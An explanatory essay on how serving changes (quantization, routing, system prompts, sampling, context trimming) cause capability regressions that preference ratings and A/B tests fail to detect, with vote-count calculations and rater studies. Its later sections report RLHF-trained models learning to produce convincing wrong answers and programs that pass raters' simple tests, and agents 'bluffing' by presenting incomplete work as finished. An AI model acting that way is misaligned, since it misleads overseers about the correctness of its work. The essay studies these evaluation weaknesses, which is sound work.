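# Why human preference ratings miss capability regressions from deployment-time changes

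## How a served model changes and how changes are tested

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then picks a token, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets during training. After training, an operator serves the model by loading the weights onto its machines and using them to answer requests from the public.

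A lot of software sits between a model's weights and the user, and the operator can change any of it. A *serving change* is any change to how an operator runs a trained model or builds it into a product, without retraining it. A *capability regression* occurs when the system completes tasks correctly less often than it did before the change.

Retraining a model is different from changing how it is served, even if the product keeps its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each major update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, involved new post-training, which is further training on sample answers and rated responses. Retrained models go through the same release tests as serving changes, so their history is still evidence of how well those tests work. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model was retrained or only served differently. In OpenAI's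 *Model Release Notes*, the January 22, 2026 entry announces a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant. The February 10 entry promises a more measured tone from the same model but does not say whether this involved training.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a date function that gives wrong answers in leap years.

The request may first reach a router, a program that picks which of several models will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It based the choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached their usage limit, a smaller version of each model answered instead.

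Operators adjust routing mostly for cost and speed. On December 11, 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company stopped automatically switching users of its free and low-cost Go plans to the reasoning model. The notes give user choice as the reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on a WIRED report, adds two others. A source said slow answers had reduced the number of daily users, and the router had increased costs by raising free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. The models' weights did not change, but a free user with a hard question now got the fast model unless they selected "Thinking" manually.

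Next, the operator puts a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually never sees, in front of the programmer's text. Operators commonly edit it to change the tone or length of responses. The January 2026 edit to GPT-5.2 Instant aimed to make the model more conversational. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, added a two-sentence instruction to its coding agent Claude Code because a new model was wordy. The instruction, quoted in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, told the agent to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more.

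A safety filter, which is a separate model or rule, may also inspect the request and block, rewrite or reroute it if it judges it risky. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers (small automated systems that sort text) that send flagged biology questions from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill. At launch the classifiers flagged almost all biology questions, including harmless ones, and an update in August 2026 cut these fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. The update was a serving change because Anthropic retrained the classifier without changing Fable 5. If the filter flags a person's harmless question about lab results, a weaker model answers it. Users normally see a notice of the switch, but in June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's effectiveness on some requests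 about developing frontier language models without telling the user. Anthropic made those fallbacks visible after an outcry.

When a request reaches the model, the machine first reads the whole prompt in one burst of computation and then produces the answer token by token, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled*. To avoid re-reading everything for each new token, it stores intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache. It also handles many users' requests together in a batch, which makes better use of the hardware. Reasoning models put more strain on memory because they write so much before they answer. In extreme cases, Li and colleagues saw a reasoning model's cache swing between 3% and 70% of the available memory, while an ordinary model's stayed under 3%. Operators therefore always have a reason to store the cache, or the weights,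 with fewer bits.

Providers may also move the model to another chip because it is cheaper or more available. Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs (Anthropic, *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*). Each platform needs its own low-level code, and a fault in that code can make answers worse on one platform while the others work normally. InfoQ (2025) reported that a compiler bug on TPUs affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

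Another setting, reasoning effort, controls how long the model thinks, and providers nearly always lower it to make responses faster. Anthropic moved Claude Code's default from high to medium in March 2026 because long thinking made the program appear frozen. OpenAI shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking settings that January after observing that "users prefer faster responses". The same update mistakenly shortened a third setting, Extended, which OpenAI restored on February 4.

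For the leap-year repair, the model's first output will probably be a tool call, which here means a command to open a file or run the tests. The harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory, runs the command and returns the result. An operator can add or remove tools, or limit what the model writes between calls. Claude Code's April instruction limited that text to 25 words. In May 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, an editing panel for documents and code, from its GPT-5.5 models and moved the panel's functions into the chat.

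The model doesn't retain the programmer's first message when the second arrives, so the harness sends the history again. An operator can shorten that history to save money and waiting time. In March 2026 Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour. After an hour the stored results had expired, so the model would have had to process the entire history again. Such trimming can remove the model's record of why it made an earlier edit, and a bug made Anthropic's version remove far more than intended.

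### Rounding the weights

Storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits is called quantization. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, describe it as the most widely used way to speed up serving. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, takes a small group of weights and lays an evenly spaced grid between the smallest and the largest. With *b* bits the grid has 2^b points, so the spacing *s* and the stored whole number *q* for a weight *x* are

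$$s = \frac{\max - \min}{2^b - 1}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x - \min}{s}\right).$$

To use the weight again, the machine computes min + *s* × *q*. If the weights range from −0.60 to 0.90, four bits give 16 grid points 0.10 apart, and eight bits give 256 points about 0.006 apart.

| Original weight | After 8-bit rounding | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | −0.600 | −0.60 |
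| −0.13 | −0.129 | −0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.90 |

At four bits, the third weight rounds to zero. One extreme value makes the rounding errors much larger. If the largest weight were 9.00 instead of 0.90, the 4-bit spacing would grow to 0.64, and −0.13 and 0.04 would both round to 0.04.

Such outliers are especially troublesome in activations, the values a model computes while it runs, where Kurtić and colleagues cite elements up to 100 times the average. This is the reason for formats such as W4A16, which keeps weights at 4 bits and activations at 16. Better methods than plain rounding, such as GPTQ, run sample text through the model and adjust the weights to offset the error. The adjustment is only meant to approximate the trained weights more closely, so it still counts as a serving change.

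### Choosing the next word

After the model has scored the candidates, sampling software picks one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose they belong to four continuations of "The test suite": *passed*, *failed*, *ran* and *sang*. The software divides each score *z* by a number *T*, the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities:

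$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

| Word | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 (T = 1) | Top-p, p = 0.9 (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| passed | 64% | 87% | 45% | 76% | 65% |
| failed | 20% | 9% | 25% | 24% | 21% |
| ran | 14% | 4% | 21% | 0 | 14% |
| sang | 2% | 0.1% | 8% | 0 | 0 |

A low temperature favours the most likely word and a high one spreads probability more evenly across words, so operators lower it for consistency and raise it for variety. At a temperature of zero, most software always picks the most likely word. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely words and rescales their probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

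Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They argued that no fixed *k* suits every context, because a small *k* risks bland text and a large *k* lets in inappropriate words. With top-p, the number of candidates varies. It also depends on temperature. In the toy example, *p* = 0.9 keeps three words at temperature 1 but only two at temperature 0.5. Finding a good temperature typically takes ad hoc experiment, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods.

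### Different, disliked or wrong

A change to a served model may alter its output, make people like the output less, or make the output correct less often. These effects are separate but easy to confuse.

A model's outputs often vary even when the operator changes nothing. Random sampling is one cause, but outputs can vary even at temperature zero. In an analysis quoted by Willison, the company Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to varying server load. Load determines how many requests share a batch, batch size can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers, and the tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. Engineers can make outputs exactly repeatable, but doing so slowed serving by about 34% on average in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The variation does not necessarily make outputs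 worse, since Li and colleagues found that larger batches did not affect accuracy.

In the leap-year example, a new version might return the same repair with different variable names, which changes the text but not what the code does. It might return a working repair with a curt explanation, which people may like less. Or it might give a warm explanation with code that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. A reader who never runs the code could well prefer that last answer.

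### The instruments

The term *preference rating* covers two kinds of human judgment. In a side-by-side rating, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The new version's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, and 50% means no difference. In a thumbs up or thumbs down rating, a person judges a single answer on its own.

Where many models compete, as on the public LMSYS Arena, Elo-style scores turn the votes into a ranking. A model that stands *d* points above another is expected to win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, so a lead of 100 points means about 64% and a lead of 10 points about 51.4%. The scores put win rates on a common scale, so they reflect correctness only to the extent that voters noticed it. Some developers replace the voters with another language model. Arena-Hard-Auto, one of the tests Kurtić and colleagues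 ran, does this on 500 prompts, and its rankings agree with human ones 89% of the time.

In an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns live users to different versions of the model and compares the groups' ratings and behaviour, such as how often they return. Random assignment makes this a good way to find out how a change affected those measures. But the measures may not reflect whether the model's work is correct, and a faster, weaker version can score well on both ratings and return visits.

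A capability evaluation scores answers against a known solution or a working check. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks with tests of whether the programs work. For the date function, the check would be a test suite that includes the year 1900. Such evaluations measure correctness directly, but only on the tasks included and in the set-up tested, so a score for the bare model may miss a fault in the harness.

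The last method is the spot check, in which experienced staff use the new version and report what seems off. Spot checks have no fixed answer key and very small samples, but they can catch problems that nobody has yet written a test for.

### OpenAI's release checks

OpenAI's May 2025 account describes how the company combined these instruments. OpenAI tested a candidate model with offline evaluations (test sets run before release) of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Internal experts also used the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mainly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, with extra testing for the most advanced models. If the candidate still looked promising, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down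 ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

In that account, only the safety evaluations appear as gates, meaning tests whose failure blocks a release. Even among these, measures of hallucination and deception were used more to track progress. OpenAI treated the mathematics and coding scores as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users" and did not say how large a drop would halt a launch. Beyond the safety gates, launch decisions rested on judgement. OpenAI published the account after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that it had launched because A/B results were good, even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. It then committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, including poor reliability, even when A/B tests look good, and to considering an opt-in trial phase before some releases.

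All of this applies to new model candidates. Serving changes can go through a much shorter process. For example, OpenAI first responded to the faulty GPT-4o update by editing the system prompt, and it released that edit late on a Sunday night.

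## How large a regression a preference test can detect

Suppose an operator starts storing a model's weights at four bits, and 4% of conversations now contain a mistake the old version would not have made. Raters then compare answers from the two versions side by side. The drop in the new version's win rate depends on how many conversations the change damages and how often raters notice the mistakes.

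### From damaged conversations to votes

Let *f* be the share of conversations that the change damages, and *d* the chance that a rater notices the damage and votes against it. The new version then loses a share *fd* of all comparisons for this reason. Assume that every other vote splits evenly, including the votes of raters who missed the damage. The new version wins half of what remains, so its win rate *w* is

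$$w = \frac{1 - fd}{2} = 0.5 - \frac{fd}{2}.$$

With *f* at 4% and *d* at 50%, the win rate is 49%, which is a deficit of about 7 Elo points.

A result of 49% could easily be chance. With *n* independent votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1/(2√*n*), or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 votes, which is more than the one-point drop. To work out how many votes would be enough, the operator first chooses two error rates. A common choice is a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equal (a one-sided 5% level) and an 80% chance of catching a real drop of the expected size (80% power). On the normal curve these correspond to 1.645 and 0.842. The number of votes is then

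$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{4\,(0.5 - w)^2} = \frac{6.18}{(fd)^2} = \frac{6.18}{0.02^2} \approx 15{,}500.$$

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses the same formula with a two-sided test and 90% power, which would raise the figure to about 26,300. Because *f* and *d* enter as a squared product, halving either one quadruples the votes needed. Turned around, the formula gives the smallest share of damaged conversations that a test of a given size has an 80% chance of catching:

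| Votes | Raters notice all damage | Raters notice half | Raters notice a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11% | 22% | cannot catch any |
| 1,000 | 8% | 16% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 8% |

Lee puts typical budgets on Chatbot Arena, the LMSYS voting site, at 500 votes or fewer per pair of models. Real tests are also somewhat less sensitive than those in the table, because the table counts only decisive votes and ties don't show which model voters prefer.

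Narrow margins are common even between different models. Lee found that six of the 34 Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes had win rates within 10 points of 50%. On BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code they are judging, 41% of comparisons were that close. A test of a serving change compares a model with an altered copy of itself, so the margin will usually be even narrower.

### When raters like the new style

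Many serving changes affect tone or length as well as correctness. Let *s* be the share of conversations in which raters pick the new version for its style, where they would otherwise have split evenly. If these are not the conversations in which raters notice damage, the win rate becomes

$$w = 0.5 + \frac{s - fd}{2}.$$

If raters prefer the new style in 6% of conversations, the win rate rises from 49% to 52%, so the worse system wins. Collecting more votes makes this wrong result more likely to be statistically significant. With about 3,900 votes, the test has an 80% chance of finding the new version significantly better. If raters prefer the new style in only 2% of conversations, that preference exactly cancels the damage they notice. The true win rate is then 50%, and collecting more votes won't reveal the regression.

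Part of *s* may be a real benefit, since people may be right to like a friendlier assistant. An operator could decide that better-liked answers in 6% of conversations are worth new mistakes in 4%. But the win rate combines the two effects and leaves out the mistakes that raters miss, so an operator who looks only at the 52% would not know there was a trade-off.

In practice, style and correctness do not always go together. Arena, the company that now runs the voting site, checked more than 1.3 million factual claims from its text comparisons and found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their accuracy. Most of the top-rated models lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. Arena compared different models, so its results do not give a value of *s* for any particular serving change.

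### Showing that a change is no worse

An operator who wants to ship a cheaper version usually hopes to find no difference. Suppose the new version wins 490 of 1,000 comparisons. The 90% confidence interval runs from 46.4% to 51.6%, and since it includes 50%, the difference is not statistically significant. But the interval also includes 47%, which would mean damage in 12% of conversations if raters notice half of it. Lee warns that inconclusive human evaluations "are not evidence of model equivalence" and may only reflect too few votes. Treating "not significant" as a pass also gives the operator an incentive to collect less data, because a harmful change is more likely to pass a smaller test.

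A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the change. The method is familiar from clinical trials, where a new treatment with fewer side effects may be worth having even if it works slightly less well. Researchers set a margin in advance, which *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018) describes as the maximum acceptable loss. Applied to win rates, the test works like this:

1. The operator fixes a margin *m*, say one percentage point.
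2. The starting assumption (the null hypothesis) is that the new version is worse by at least the margin, so *w* ≤ 0.5 − *m*.
3. The change passes only if the lower end of the 90% confidence interval lies above 0.5 − *m*. A change that sits exactly on the margin then has a 5% chance of passing.

The test needs 6.18/(4*m*²) votes to have an 80% chance of passing a version that is truly equal to the old one. That is about 3,900 votes for a two-point margin, 15,500 for one point and 62,000 for half a point. The version that won 490 of 1,000 votes fails at all three margins. If it had won 49,000 of 100,000, the interval would run from 48.7% to 49.3%, so it would be significantly worse than the old version but still within a two-point margin.

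*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses such tests. Some metrics must improve, while others, called guardrails, must pass a non-inferiority test. Spotify also tests both kinds of metric for deterioration, which would flag the 100,000-vote case above. Because every guardrail must pass, the operator needs more power for each one but not a stricter significance level. With five independent guardrails at 80% power each, a harmless change would pass all five about a third of the time.

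Even a well-run non-inferiority test on win rates can miss a regression, though. A margin of *m* permits damage in up to 2*m*/*d* of conversations, where *d* is the share of damaged conversations in which raters notice the damage. A one-point margin therefore allows damage in 4% of conversations if raters notice half of it, and in 20% if they notice a tenth. A worse system with a true win rate of 52% would pass almost every time.

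The margin makes more sense when applied to a correctness score. Patodiya (2026), in *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, tested versions of a coding model on 542 programming tasks with a margin of three points, or about 16 tasks. For the smallest model, the 4-bit file's loss was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.036 before correction, 0.142 after), but the file also failed the non-inferiority test. A rule that blocked only significant losses would have allowed it. Patodiya chose the margin after seeing the data, so the larger models' passing results are less convincing. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) registered a three-point margin in advance and sorted its pooled results into "equivalent", "meaningfully worse" and "inconclusive", so that a lack of data would not be mistaken for equivalence.

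### Dilution by easy traffic

Raters can only notice damage in the conversations they see, and most of those may be easy. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a weaker model, Llama-2-70b-chat, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another language model as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. If people mostly ask about films, their ratings will barely show even a large gap in ability.

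Suppose difficult programming makes up 10% of traffic and a change damages 40% of it. Across all traffic, *f* is 4% and the test needs 15,500 votes. If raters see only difficult programming, *f* is 40%, the win rate falls to 40%, and about 155 votes are enough. The operator would have to sort through about 1,550 conversations to find 155 about difficult programming, but that is still only a tenth of 15,500.

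Live A/B tests have the same problem. One remedy is triggered analysis, which counts only the users whom the change affected. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) explains that including everyone else dilutes the effect. Triggering suits a new safety filter, because the operator can log which requests it would block or reroute. It suits quantization less well, because rounding can change the wording of almost any long answer, so selecting the conversations where the two versions differ would exclude very few. Finding those conversations also takes a lot of computation, as *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) points out. For a language model, it would mean running both versions on every request.

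### Damage that appears later

Conversations in the data that Chiang and colleagues analysed averaged 1.3 turns. Work with agents takes much longer, and sessions on Arena's agent platform averaged about 16.5 tool calls in one week of 2026.

Small faults add up over many steps. Suppose a change adds a 0.25% chance of a serious mistake at each of 16 steps. If the mistakes are independent and the agent never recovers, about 4% of tasks go wrong. If raters judge single steps, *f* is only 0.25%, and at *d* = 50% the test would need about four million votes. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so the damage would accumulate more slowly.

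A rater who sees only one turn sometimes cannot detect a regression. When Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from idle Claude Code sessions, the change did not affect the first answer in a session, so *d* was zero for that answer however careful the rater was.

Seeing the whole session helps users spot damage, but they can still miss it. Arena found that agents occasionally present incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing". It now ranks agents by measures taken over the session instead of by pairwise votes. Some depend on the user, such as final approval of a task and whether the user accepts a correction. Others come from the software, such as how many attempts the agent needs to recover from a failed command, and these can register damage that the user overlooks.

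### When worse results improve the metrics

User behaviour in an A/B test can mislead too. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on Microsoft's Bing search engine in which a bug produced very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements when the ordinary results were less relevant. Bing's executives tracked query share and revenue as long-term goals, so the bug looked like a large improvement by those measures.

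To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

$$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a rise may mean people are struggling and a fall may mean they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended sessions per user as the key metric to increase, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. They wanted queries per session to fall, as long as people still completed their tasks. They used lifetime customer value as their general guide for choosing metrics.

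The same thing could happen to a chatbot, although the Bing case involved neither a language model nor a preference rating. A programmer whose leap-year fix fails will send more messages, so messages per user could rise after a regression. Sessions per user is a safer measure, but it could also rise, because the programmer may return the next day to fix code that broke overnight.

Long-run measures raise *d* for delayed damage because users have time to encounter it, but they don't always raise precision. Kohavi and colleagues found that, for several of Bing's key metrics, the confidence interval around the percentage change did not narrow as an experiment ran longer.

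Long-run comparisons also need both versions to run at the same time, because people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million blind Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. In the example of 4% damage, complaints would rise by two points if everyone who noticed complained. Drift at the Arena rate would produce the same rise in about five weeks with no change to the model. An operator who compared thumbs-down rates before and after a release could easily confuse this drift with a regression. A side-by-side test or a simultaneous A/B test avoids the problem.

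### Building a more sensitive test

Defenders of preference tests can fairly reply that these are problems of design, and that an operator can raise *n*, *f* and *d*.

Large companies can raise *n*. In early 2024 Chatbot Arena collected 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day across all its models, so a single 15,500-vote test would have used more than a week of the site's votes. By June 2026 Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million total votes and over 10 million monthly users. An operator of that size could detect a true win rate of 49%. But if raters notice only a tenth of the damage, detecting the same regression takes about 386,000 votes.

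Selecting difficult prompts raises *f* when the damage falls mainly on difficult work. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes a filter that uses a language model to select prompts typical of experts, about 5.5% of the total. With equal numbers of votes, the scores of the top 30 models spanned 84 points on these prompts and 56 on general prompts. A gap 1.5 times as wide takes fewer than half as many votes to detect. The filter can also reverse a ranking. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses December 2025 data, Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4.1 by 5 points on general prompts and led by 105 on expert ones. Those gaps correspond to expected win rates against Grok of about 49% and 65%.

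Curated prompts do not always widen the gap between models. Lee found that variation between prompts was lower by a factor of about 1.5 on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, than on Arena. The median margin was also slightly smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points against 32.1), though the two samples contained different pairs of models.

Expert raters raise *d*. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to re-judge 160 Arena comparisons, checking facts with a search engine. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the original users' votes against Llama-2-13b, and 89% and 87% of the votes from the two experts. Against GPT-3.5, it won 76% of users' votes and 83% and 89% of the experts' votes. At those margins, a test with experts would need roughly 30% to 55% fewer votes than one with users, but each expert vote took three to five minutes.

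None of these remedies removes the style preference *s*, and in the 52% example only one of them overcomes it. A larger sample leaves the win rate at 52%. Raters who notice every mistake but still like the new style in 6% of conversations lower it only to 51%, so the worse system still wins. Restricting the test to the difficult programming prompts, where *f* is 40%, lowers it to 43% even if raters miss half the damage, and about 315 votes would then be enough to detect the regression.

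That only works if the operator knows which types of prompt to test. Lee proposes collecting a few votes on every type first, then collecting the rest on the types where the versions differ most. This helps when the differences are concentrated in a few types, but Lee proves that when they are spread thinly across many, no allocation does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to its share of traffic. An operator can also run the code that both versions write through a test suite, where style doesn't affect the score.

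## Experiments on what human raters notice

Researchers have measured how often raters notice mistakes by asking them to judge answers whose correctness the researchers had checked separately. Almost all of these studies compare different models, or one model before and after further training. They show how people judge answers in general, but the rates may differ for a model that an operator has quantized or given a new system prompt.

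### Confident answers with wrong content

In early 2023 many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built their own imitations for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), starting from models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

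On tests with known answers, the imitations scored no higher than the models they started from, and sometimes lower. The tests covered exam questions (MMLU), factual questions (Natural Questions) and short programs (HumanEval). When asked about two machine-learning algorithms, one imitation copied ChatGPT's format of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong.

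The 70% figure includes ties, and the researchers had removed coding prompts because crowdworkers could not review them reliably. The raters had some good reasons for their scores, since the imitations stayed on task while the original models often failed to follow instructions. Ratings also rose when the researchers started from a larger and more capable model, so people responded to some real differences in ability. GPT-4 produced the same trends when it replaced the human judges, so an automated judge would not have exposed the problem. Arena's later accuracy check supports the same conclusion across many more models.

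Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to testing a serving change. They varied the system prompt for five models without changing the weights, and raters could not see the prompt. One prompt told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

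| System prompt | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by the researchers | Crowd rate as a share of the researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column may overstate how many errors the crowd caught, because some of the answers it marked may have been correct. If a change damaged 4% of conversations, a test with 80% power would need about 86,000 votes from raters who catch 21% of the damage, and about 480,000 from raters who catch 9%.

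A separate group of raters gave the assertive answers slightly higher quality scores, but the experiment doesn't establish that the serving change reduced capability. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per prompt, so the rise in wrong answers from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three answers and could be chance. They also knew what they were testing when they marked the errors.

Even when raters notice an error, they may not penalise it much. In another part of the study, covering 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it far less. Overall scores reflected the errors more closely when raters had to look for specific faults before giving a score, so any operator who relies on ratings could easily improve them by using this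 order.

### Answers trained to win approval

Most chatbots have had some training on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a chatbot to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. If the reward model gives high scores to answers that merely look right, the chatbot may learn to produce them.

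Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to reading questions. Each rater saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide. Another ten raters, students with Python experience, judged programs and had ten minutes for each one, during which they could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

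| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved correctness. On the reading task, raters approved more than half of the trained models' wrong answers. The true rate may be slightly higher, because Wen and colleagues counted a rater who was exactly 50% confident as rejecting the answer.

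The students wrote a few simple tests and ran the code on them, but some wrong programs from the trained model passed every test, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. The benchmark's own suites averaged 34 tests per problem. The students did not rush the trained model's programs, on which they spent slightly more time (558 seconds against 540). However, the researchers had rewarded that model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study showed that raters relied on tests like these, so the training targeted the same weakness that the experiment measured.

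In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported more serious faults in the training. The code had shortened the stories so much that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the story. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human raters.

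Their criticism makes the experiment poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does to a model. It matters less for the measurements of the raters, who approved wrong answers even with the passage in front of them. A serving change such as quantization doesn't train a model to persuade anyone, so the mistakes it introduces may be easier to spot than those of the trained models. The "before" column, where raters approved 30% to 47% of wrong answers, may be a better guide to how often they would miss such mistakes, although a commercial chatbot has usually had preference training already.

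Raters in a preference test also have an advantage over Wen's raters because they see two answers side by side. If the old version gives one date for an event and the new version gives another, the rater at least knows that something is wrong.

### Length and citations in arena votes

Public voting sites collect far more judgements than these experiments, but most of their questions come with no answer key. Researchers can still examine which visible features of an answer go with winning. They take the Bradley-Terry model, the formula behind Elo-style scores, and add a term for style:

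$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta x)}}.$$

Here *θ* is each model's strength, *x* is the normalised difference in length between the two answers, and *β* is the weight given to length when the formula is fitted to the votes. Citations, headings or lists can each have their own term. Ranking the models by *θ* alone, a style-adjusted score, estimates how they would compare if their answers matched on those features.

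*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 12,652 votes on chatbots that search the web. Length had a weight of 0.334, which means that between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer would win about 58% of votes. The number of citations had a weight of 0.209, which gives a win rate of about 55%. If length itself caused these wins, an extra eighth of a unit would raise the win rate by about one percentage point, enough to hide damage to 4% of conversations when raters notice half of it.

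Raters favored irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Hosking and colleagues had shown that a confident tone can hide errors, and this later result suggests that citations can also make unsupported claims seem credible.

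Miroyan and colleagues describe their findings as purely correlational. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, in which case adjusting the score for style removes some credit for real quality as well as for padding. Their data partly fit this explanation, since the weight for length fell to 0.156 on simple factual questions, where extra text is less useful.

On SciArena, researchers vote on answers to scientific questions. *SciArena* (2025) reports a length weight of 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena, and finds that voters clearly preferred citations that matched the text. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 SciArena votes by 102 researchers, who could open the cited sources. After accounting for how much content appeared in only one of the two answers, they found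 no significant preference for length. One standard deviation more of this unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points. More varied sources raised it by 1.8 points, while a larger number of citations lowered it by 3.5. In a set of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhDs penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

Some of the apparent bias towards length may therefore be a preference for content, and experts who can open the sources seem less swayed by the number of citations. Language models used as judges did not reliably behave like these experts. Two of the four that Hou and colleagues tested, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers.

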